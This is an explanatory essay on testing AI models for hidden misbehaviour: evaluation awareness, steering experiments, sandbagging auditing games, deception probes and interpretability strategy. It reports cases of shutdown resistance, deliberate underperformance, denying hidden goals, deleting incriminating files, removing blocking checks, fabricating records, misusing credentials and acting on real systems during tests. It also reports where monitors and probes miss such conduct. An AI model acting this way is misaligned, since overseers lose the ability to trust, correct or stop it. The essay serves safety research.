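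Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to measure. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation acted on real systems outside their tests, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but developers often switch such safeguards off to measure what a model does without them. A test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI has since added stricter isolation and monitoring, and paused work that did not comply. Anthropic temporarily halted its external cyber evaluations, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

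Isolation makes a test safer but less like deployment. UK AISI avoided risk to real systems by having other language models simulate every tool Astra used, but the simulations also produced some of the inaccuracies that Astra detected. A test with real internet access would be harder to recognise as a test, but a failure could harm real people.

### Searching harder, and watching after release

Supporters of behavioural testing can reply that many of these problems come from weak tests. Developers can improve elicitation, the methods used to bring out a model's full abilities or worst behaviour. OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures in other models. According to Infobae, these agents found that models had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user.

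Finding a failure is valuable because a single one is enough to refute a claim that there are none. If a search finds nothing, its value depends on how likely it was to find a failure that existed. Researchers can estimate this by planting flaws and seeing how often the search finds them, but they again have to assume that natural flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones.

More realistic tests reduce the difference between testing and deployment. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding work, keeping each earlier conversation fixed and having Astra produce the next turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

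Astra still mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. Serious flags fell slightly more, by about 57%, among tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation. That is fairly good evidence that spoken awareness does not explain Astra's improvement, though unspoken awareness might. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It also reports that models with better scores on the warnings test tended to do better in real use, so a test that gets the failure rate wrong may still rank models usefully.

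Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition of a test from the inside, as Anthropic did by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Monitoring after release doesn't depend on how closely a test resembles deployment, because it observes deployment itself, and heavy use soon supplies far more cases than any test. Drug regulators rely on it to find side effects too rare to appear in trials. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. But Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, which makes some kinds of misbehaviour harder to detect. Monitoring also works best for failures that people can stop or repair, and if the first serious failure is catastrophic, monitoring may detect it too late.

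Even perfect records of a model's outputs may not show whether it is deliberately underperforming. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) works out conditions under which no examination of behaviour can reveal this. It recommends giving evaluators a more detailed view of the system, or a source of information that the system does not control.

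## Can evidence from inside a model show what behavioural tests miss?

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its activations may reveal this even when its outputs do not. Researchers have looked for such evidence in Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before Anthropic released it, and in model organisms whose flaws were known.

### Steering a model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete evidence against itself during a maintenance window, when nothing would be logged. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model misbehaved in none of the scenarios, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also said that it seemed to be in a test more than 80% of the time, so it might have misbehaved less often just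 because it was better at recognising tests, rather than because it was better behaved.

To find out, the researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted the activation at the end of the second prompt from that at the end of the first. Then they ran the scenarios again, steering the model away from one vector at a time at every position in the text.

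Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. For most of the vectors, the misbehaviour rate was either zero or between 1 and 5%.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the experiment as revealing misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. That figure is close to the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Even for the one steered model, 8 cases out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15%.

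The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model mentioned testing every time and never misbehaved. With steering, it misbehaved in only one or a few cases, whereas Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in over 40% of these scenarios. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain only a small part of the improvement over Sonnet 4 in these scenarios, unless steering left much of the awareness intact.

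### Did steering remove awareness or add misbehaviour?

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction could disrupt it and make it behave worse. Anthropic checked for this by steering with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the other SAE vectors. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the other vectors did and caused no misbehaviour, so steering of that size is not enough on its own to cause misbehaviour.

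The researchers did not match the lengths of the random features to those of the four vectors from pairs of prompts. According to Google DeepMind, the most effective vector came from one of those pairs. If so, the highest rate of misbehaviour has no properly matched control.

Random vectors also cannot rule out a more specific confound. Suppose a vector is the sum of two parts, $v = a + e$, where $a$ represents awareness of a test and $e$ represents ethical restraint. Subtracting $\alpha v$ from an activation $h$ then gives

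$$h' = h - \alpha a - \alpha e.$$

The model would mention testing less and misbehave more, even if awareness did not affect its behaviour. A random vector would contain little of $e$, so it would seem harmless.

Anthropic cannot rule out this explanation but thinks it less likely, because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct and the SAE features do not appear to represent ethics. This is only moderately reassuring, because feature labels have been unreliable in other tests. Steering with a vector for "fake or suspicious content" could also make a model less wary in general, and it might then go along with dubious requests outside tests too.

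Another of Anthropic's results weakly supports the idea that the vectors work by removing awareness of being tested. In scenarios about financial crime, the unsteered model mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and subtracting the vectors caused no misbehaviour. However, these scenarios may just have been less likely to prompt misbehaviour.

A model organism that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere would allow a stronger check. Researchers would know how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so they could see whether steering reproduces that behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in evaluations.

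Anthropic also looked for evidence without steering. Researchers took 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, excluded those that mentioned testing, and used four of the SAE features to predict which of the rest were misaligned. The predictions were only slightly better than chance. Together with the steering results, this is fairly good evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour to some extent.

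The steering experiment is weaker evidence about why Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently when it recognises a test. Google DeepMind writes that the model was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic points out that the results can be explained without strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. The steered model also sometimes deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually comes before misconduct, so steering may have damaged its reasoning.

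Anthropic recommended that developers make internal audits a standard part of testing before release. Its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's internals, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that card.

### Blinded auditing games

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had never suspected a test, so there was no right answer to check the steering against. An auditing game provides one, because one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

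Sam Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Seth and Sankarapu treat the game as support for internal evidence, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to data. But a team that can search the training data may find the objective there without understanding the model. Because the teams differed in their access to both the data and the model's internals, the game does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

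Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the auditors' task harder by including benign models. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which showed that they could do better. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviours, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, and padded the third, a small model, to look like a larger one.

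The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models, and it recommended deploying Cedar, a sandbagger. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes.

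The blue team would have done somewhat better if it had relied more on its probes, which correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team had no good way to tell false alarms from real ones. The rules barred the red team from training its models against internal detectors, and such training may degrade internal signals.

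In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. A single demonstration restored a sandbagger's full performance on a task. This exposed Cedar as a sandbagger and helped the team clear one benign model. But the team ran out of time to train the other sandbagger on the one task where it was underperforming, and so became less suspicious of it. The final score was two out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from coin flips.

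Training was the blue team's best detection method, although it sometimes improved benign models too. It requires access to the weights but no understanding of them, since the evidence is a change in test scores. The game involved only one blue team and a handful of models, too few to give reliable detection rates for any method.

### Comparing auditing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, because human auditors can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.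 It ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by removing the chat format and having the model continue varied plain-text openings written by a helper model. Two other tools that used a helper model but no internal evidence raised it to 53.2% and 51.6%.

Tools that used internals did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

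- On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.
- On models that had learned from example conversations, again with the milder training, they made almost no difference.
- On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with them than with chat alone.

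SAEs helped little overall, except with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one model with this bias, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when it used the text-continuation tool with a helper.

The tools differed in more than whether they used the model's internals or its outputs. Without the helper model, the text-continuation tool and two related tools did no better than ordinary chat. The helper could write new prompts in response to the agent's hints, while most of the internal tools read activations from 50 generic prompts. The researchers had worked on filtering the internal tools' output, but better versions might still close some of the gap. The results are therefore better evidence about which of these tools, as built, help an auditor than about how much information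 the activations contain.

The agent often failed even when it had the right information. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. One internal tool steered models towards honesty, and they often admitted to misalignment they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Steering can evidently produce signs of a flaw that isn't there, so the confound in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment is more than a theoretical worry.

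*How to train your model organism* (2026) later audited 163 models with planted biases and also found that results depend on how a model was made. One internal tool revealed less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (correlation −0.40), and more about a race bias in models that had learned their training task more accurately (+0.49). A tool's success rate on one set of model organisms may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on another set, and an even poorer guide to how well it finds natural flaws.

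### How many lies does a probe catch?

The laboratory in the invented example assumed that its probe tracked deception in general. Researchers often build such a probe from simple statements of fact, such as one about the blue whale. The model processes each statement twice, once when told to pretend to be honest and once when told to pretend to be deceptive. Researchers then train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart.

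Natarajan and colleagues report that the original version of this probe had an AUC above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading. Seth and Sankarapu report that it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1%. But when Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets, the average AUC was 0.689. The AUC was 0.984 on a dataset where the model had been told to lie, and 0.374 on one where pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

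Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers, but probes trained on other material often failed to separate them. Some of the near-perfect scores may also have come from accidental differences between the two kinds of answer. A developer looking for an unknown kind of deception has no examples of it to train on, so the lower scores of the probes trained on other material are probably more relevant.

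A probe can also have a high AUC but perform poorly at the thresholds a developer would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on records of AI agents at work. The probe for falsified information had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a 1% false-positive rate. Gemini produced the records, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same text. The probe therefore had no access to information inside Gemini that did not appear in the text.

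Even low false-positive rates cause trouble when lies are rare. If a fraction $\pi$ of answers are lies, and a probe catches a fraction $r$ of the lies and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the honest answers, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

With $r = 0.95$, $f = 0.01$ and one lie per 1,000 answers, only about 9% of flagged answers would be lies. A flag alone would therefore be weak evidence of lying, but the probe could still be useful for choosing which answers a person or a more expensive monitor should check.

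SAE features have not done better at this task. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which automatically labelled features performed poorly at detecting deception. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs on their sandbagging models after the game, when the researchers already knew the answers. The SAEs showed some promise, but there was no strong evidence that they would have let the blue team win.

### Larger probes and more varied lies

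Some of these failures may come from small, narrow training sets. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. They avoided the question of deceptive intent by looking only for statements the model believes to be false. Some of their probes were more flexible than linear ones, such as the "axial" probe, a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) that combines activations from six layers and many positions in the text.

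They first tried the probes on agents told to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, and read its activations as it answered. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On one model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor running on the model Kimi K3 did.

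This is one of the stronger results for internal evidence, because the probes had to work on long tasks quite unlike most of their training data. They also take much less compute to run than a second language model. But the text monitors could not read the agents' chain of thought, which might have revealed the side task. Several leading commercial models did worse as monitors partly because their providers blocked many of the requests.

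The probes also detected lies that nobody had planted for the experiment. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model tested, every type of probe distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. The test included only answers that the judge rated as clearly true or clearly false, which made the task easier.

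### The same denial from two models

It can be impossible to tell from a transcript whether a model is lying about its goals, since the same denial may be true for one model and false for another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes could detect such lies in eight model organisms, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They compared denials of each model's real goal with denials of goals it did not have. The axial probe distinguished the two with an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting.

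A much simpler method did about as well as the axial probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", which requires its output probabilities but not its activations. The simpler method's median AUC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. As with SAEs, a method that used the model's internals worked but did not clearly beat the simple baseline.

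The way the lies were selected also favours detection. To be confident that the model knew it was lying, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor had flagged after reading the model's chain of thought. The probe did not see that reasoning, but the test still excludes lies that neither the model's answer nor its written reasoning reveals. Developers most need internal evidence for those lies.

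If the prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer, one of the eight models steered questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. With free users it behaved normally. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, which is no more than its false-positive rate of 2%.

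Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the denial may not be a lie, and the probe would be correct not to flag it. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would still miss the goal. Seth and Sankarapu argue that internal evidence is necessary for claims that a model has no hidden objective, but is not yet mature enough to establish them. An auditor using this kind of probe would also have to find the situation in which the objective is active, as with behavioural tests.

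## Should interpretability research be judged by task results or by understanding?

When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models with hidden goals, asking the model whether it had been truthful worked about as well as their best probe. If simple methods keep matching complicated ones, perhaps researchers should stop trying to understand models completely and work on whatever performs best. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, announced such a change on 1 December 2025. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the aim of understanding models completely.

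### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

The Google DeepMind team used to aim at reverse-engineering neural networks, or working out their mechanisms as completely as possible. Now it mainly wants to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, turn out well. It tells researchers to choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help with this, and then a proxy task they can measure on today's models. If the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers more confident of reaching the North Star.

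The main argument for proxy tasks is that researchers easily fool themselves. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately. Nobody knew what a smaller reconstruction error would make possible. The team learned much more when it tested SAEs on practical tasks and found that simpler tools worked better.

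A proxy task can also test an explanation. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. The base model could also do this fairly well when given the "Wait". The researchers guessed that it already had the ability but failed to use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which it might not have done if the guess had been wrong.

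The team also wants researchers to try simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model. But Google DeepMind notes that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

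Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but for a limited time, often two weeks. If they have not found a task that confirms their insight by then, they should usually move on. The team wants ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one approach among several, but thinks it should also be judged by its results on tasks.

Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, the team's favourite example, started from an open question rather than a proxy task. Jack Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. In another project he supervised, researchers explored for a month or two before finding a direction that seems to represent the model's usual character as an assistant. Google DeepMind attributes these successes to good judgement and early access to new models,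 which most researchers do not have. That reasonably defends the two-week limit as advice to most researchers, but it also suggests the limit would have stopped some of the best work.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

A measure tends to become less reliable when people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that flags a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a benchmark while missing strategic deception completely.

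Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and the model openly plans 90 of them in its chain of thought. Detector A catches all 90 of these and none of the other 10. Detector B catches 70% of both kinds. A catches 90 lies in total and B catches 70, so researchers choose A. If a later model openly plans only 10 of its 100 lies, A will catch 10 and B will still catch 70. By relying on the benchmark, the researchers have chosen the worse detector for the later model, even though nobody tuned A to exploit the benchmark.

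The team advises researchers to look for ways their proxy could stop measuring progress toward the goal, test on different data, and replace the proxy if necessary. This helps with the problems researchers anticipate, but less with future models, which nobody can test yet. Proxies are already unreliable on current models. For example, Anthropic's research agents made large gains on one benchmark for hidden instructions and almost none on another.

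One commenter on DeepMind's post suggested using model organisms with properties that future models will probably have. For example, researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by forcing its answer to begin with "My secret plan is", but this may work only because current models do not recognise the trick. Researchers could train a model to recognise it and test whether it still works. The DeepMind team mostly prefers problems that occur in real models, because artificial ones can have quirks that do not generalise. For a narrow question like this one, though, the model organism seems the better proxy, since no current model naturally recognises the trick.

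### Gao's case for understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger. A programmer who looks for a fault by printing a few values learns only a little from each run. A debugger lets her pause the program and inspect its state, and she may suddenly notice several false assumptions she did not know she was making. Gao argues that mechanistic understanding would give researchers a similar advantage when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, for instance when they suspect that it is secretly working against them.

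Gao also argues that people who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He compares using methods that nobody understands to fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until the fault goes away. In the invented example of the honesty penalty, a laboratory that understood how its chatbot produced lies might foresee that a new design would store the relevant information where the penalty could not reach it. A laboratory that had only seen good test scores might not find out until after deployment. Gao expects AGI to be very different from current models, so he thinks such warnings will matter.

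A correct explanation would have these advantages, but a wrong one could make developers overconfident. Gao therefore wants stricter measures of understanding. One is to replace a model's activations with those predicted from researchers' descriptions of its features, and see whether the model still performs as well. Another is to apply causal scrubbing to circuits. He also thinks researchers have little incentive to write up a more rigorous explanation, because it may look no more impressive than an earlier, weaker one.

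A commenter on Gao's post replied that full understanding is unattainable because a large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. A weaker goal would be for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, she would have to show that no structure elsewhere in the model changes it, which again involves the whole model. If she settles for an answer that is probably right, self-repair can still mislead her, and it is unclear how her goal differs from DeepMind's. The commenter still likes most of the ambitious projects and thinks they are more likely to apply to very different future systems, and Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible. The objection therefore counts more against the stated goal than against the research.

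### Discoveries that nobody planned

Another objection to Google DeepMind's strategy is that major discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce some of the most important insights, but thinks too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Famous discoveries are also a biased sample, since few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing.

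*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses the example of Galileo, who improved the telescope and showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal distant ships. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the post. The corrected story supports research on a deep question that new instruments can help to answer, and the best ambitious interpretability is research of this kind.

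Bau also wants to know what thinking and meaning are, whether or not the answers are useful. The DeepMind team accepts that its discussion of North Stars is less relevant to people with such goals, but still thinks they should test their insights. This part of the disagreement is about the purpose of research, so no result about safety could settle it.

### The record of interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had already argued against mechanistic interpretability before DeepMind's announcement, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). He argues that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might be a paragraph long. An explanation that short leaves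 out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks's examples include a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried another dataset. In another example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components that a model with 70 billion weights used for one task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks concludes that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". He recommends representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits.

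The complexity argument is a good reason to doubt short explanations of a whole model. It is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, some of which have led to successful predictions. The vectors Anthropic used to steer Sonnet 4.5 are close to what Hendrycks recommends, so he and the DeepMind team agree more than you would expect from their labels. His alternative also has to beat simple baselines, and when Wu and colleagues compared prompting with steering by such vectors on 500 concepts, prompting did far better.

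In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) is more positive about the field's record. He argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed systems that people built. He also lists cases where analysis led to better models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to find a better classifier. Studies of how language models represent word order later helped developers build models that can handle very long texts.

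These examples show that studying models can be useful, but most are improvements in capability, and Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis. He concedes that interpretability has had no comparable success in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural tests in the near term. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and models are tested in more adversarial conditions.

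### Explanations that nobody has to read

Paul Christiano, who co-proposed AI debate, returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that there is a good mechanistic explanation for everything a neural network, or any other computation, does. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, and he gives this a less than 50% chance.

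By an explanation, ARC means something that lets a computer estimate how a model will behave without running it many times. Normally, researchers estimate a failure rate $p$ by running the model $n$ times and counting failures. The typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

so halving the error takes four times as many runs. ARC conjectures that estimates based on mechanisms can improve faster than this as researchers spend more computing power. For a chess program, the explanation should predict how often it wins from a given position at less cost than playing the games. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the predicted chance of winning should fall there.

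People would not need to be able to read such an explanation. This avoids the objection that a model has too much detail for a human mind, but it also means researchers would learn only what they asked about. Christiano says the method would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. It might instead give a high probability that something would look badly wrong if people investigated, unless the model could also hide the evidence from an investigation.

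ARC's programme is as ambitious as Gao's, but it has a clear task. Researchers can give a mechanistic method and ordinary sampling the same amount of compute and compare their errors. So far ARC cannot explain even the simplest networks, such as the AlgZoo models, which have fewer than 1,500 weights each. Christiano guesses that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He considers that excellent value for a small organisation. If the approach is wrong, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

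### Will results on present models transfer?

Gao expects future systems to be very different from today's. The DeepMind team thinks that if AGI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. Christiano agrees, since he thinks his 2016 description of advanced AI fits the systems of 2026 well and expects even smaller changes from here. But he still sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People may become unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, and this could happen without any change in how models are built.

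To test transfer, researchers could record which methods do best on proxy tasks now and which failures mechanistic explanations predict, then check both on later models. If the same methods kept doing best over several generations, including one with a new design, Gao's supporters should become less worried about simple methods. If those methods failed suddenly in ways an explanation had predicted, DeepMind's supporters should put more effort into explanations. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that interpretability has mostly explained things after the fact and has shown little ability to predict them. Gao and colleagues' prediction that a small model would fail on long nested lists is a counterexample, but there are few like it for large models.

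### How much time is left?

The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away. If there is a 40% chance of AGI within five years, a programme that needs ten years has at least a 40% chance of coming too late. The team adds that regular feedback would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years away.

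Christiano also thinks time is short, but he draws a different conclusion. If existing methods fail, he expects governments and developers to gain months or years by slowing down, but not decades. He expects that period to be chaotic, so he wants people to do the difficult thinking beforehand. A short deadline is therefore a reason to prefer quick methods only if they are likely to keep working.

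The most useful evidence may be how far AI can automate interpretability research. ARC is hiring someone to lead this work. If AI agents began explaining small networks reliably, and then larger ones at a reasonable cost, people who favour DeepMind's approach because time is short should reconsider. If ARC's methods still could not explain the AlgZoo models after a year of heavy AI assistance, supporters of the ambitious programme should doubt that it will finish in time.

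### How useful is partial understanding?

The podcast host Robert Wiblin, summarising a July 2025 interview with Nanda, writes that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. If the misses are independent from one attempt to the next, such a tool will almost certainly find any given concept in that 90% after a few attempts, but more attempts will never reveal the other 10%. The tool would therefore be very useful for finding problems but much less useful for showing that there are none.

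Whether partial explanations are enough depends on what they leave out. The DeepMind team suspects that models combine clear structures, which drive most of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. The team is content to leave much of that tail unexplained, but Hendrycks thinks the unusual cases matter most for safety. Researchers could plant common and rare flaws in models and see which ones partial methods miss. If the missed flaws were mostly rare and dangerous, the DeepMind team should want more complete explanations. If partial methods kept finding serious flaws that good behavioural tests had missed, Gao and Christiano would have less reason to insist on completeness.

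Models may also learn to evade partial methods, as a chatbot might under the honesty penalty. A commenter on Gao's post hoped that deeper understanding would be harder to evade. Researchers could test this by training some models against partial methods and others against deeper explanations. If the deeper explanations failed just as quickly, complete explanations would lack one of their main advantages.

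## How far should a mechanistic argument raise the probability that a method works?

Part of the disagreement between Google DeepMind's team and Leo Gao is about how much an untested explanation should count as evidence. Probability theory shows which numbers the answer depends on, and records from medicine and the software industry help to estimate some of them.

### Mechanisms set the starting point, and tests move it

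Stegenga, in *Evidence of effectiveness*, applies Bayes' theorem to the medical debate. Let $W$ mean that a method works, $F$ that it fails, and $E$ the test result. Then

$$P(W \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(E)}.$$

$P(W)$ is the prior, the probability that the method works before the test. Knowledge of the mechanism is one influence on it, and earlier test results are another. Dividing by the same equation for $F$ gives a more convenient form:

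$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid F)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often working and failing methods would produce the result.

Stegenga thinks this explains why both sides of the debate can sound right. If the prior is near the middle and the test is decisive, the mechanism hardly matters. James Lind found in the eighteenth century that citrus juice helped sailors with scurvy, long before anyone knew about vitamins. If the prior is close to 0 or 1, an ordinary test result changes little, which is why readers could dismiss the trial of retroactive prayer. But people have to think about mechanisms to judge whether a prior is extreme, so Stegenga concludes that even those who trust only trials need some mechanistic knowledge.

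The standard objection is that two scientists can choose different priors for the same hypothesis. Stegenga replies that facts and theory limit the choice, and that the argument needs only a rough distinction between extreme priors (perhaps below 0.1 or above 0.9) and moderate ones (around 0.3 to 0.7). That distinction may settle a philosophical debate, but it is too rough for deciding whether to use a method.

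A worthless mechanistic argument should leave the probability that a method works at the success rate of similar ideas, which may be far from 50%. If one drug in ten succeeds, a drug with a worthless argument behind it has a 10% chance. Stegenga says that mechanistic reasoning, if typically unreliable, should not push a prior towards either extreme. But Stegenga sets aside earlier statistical evidence at this point, and in practice that evidence is the best place to start.

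Researchers who adjust their explanation after seeing a test result cannot use the adjusted explanation to raise the prior for that test, because that would count the same evidence twice.

### Multiplying the links

The invented honesty penalty works if five links hold. If each has a 90% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If a mechanistic argument depends on five independent links and a laboratory is 80% confident in each, its confidence in the whole chain should be about 33%. To be 90% confident in the whole chain, it would need about 98% confidence in each link.

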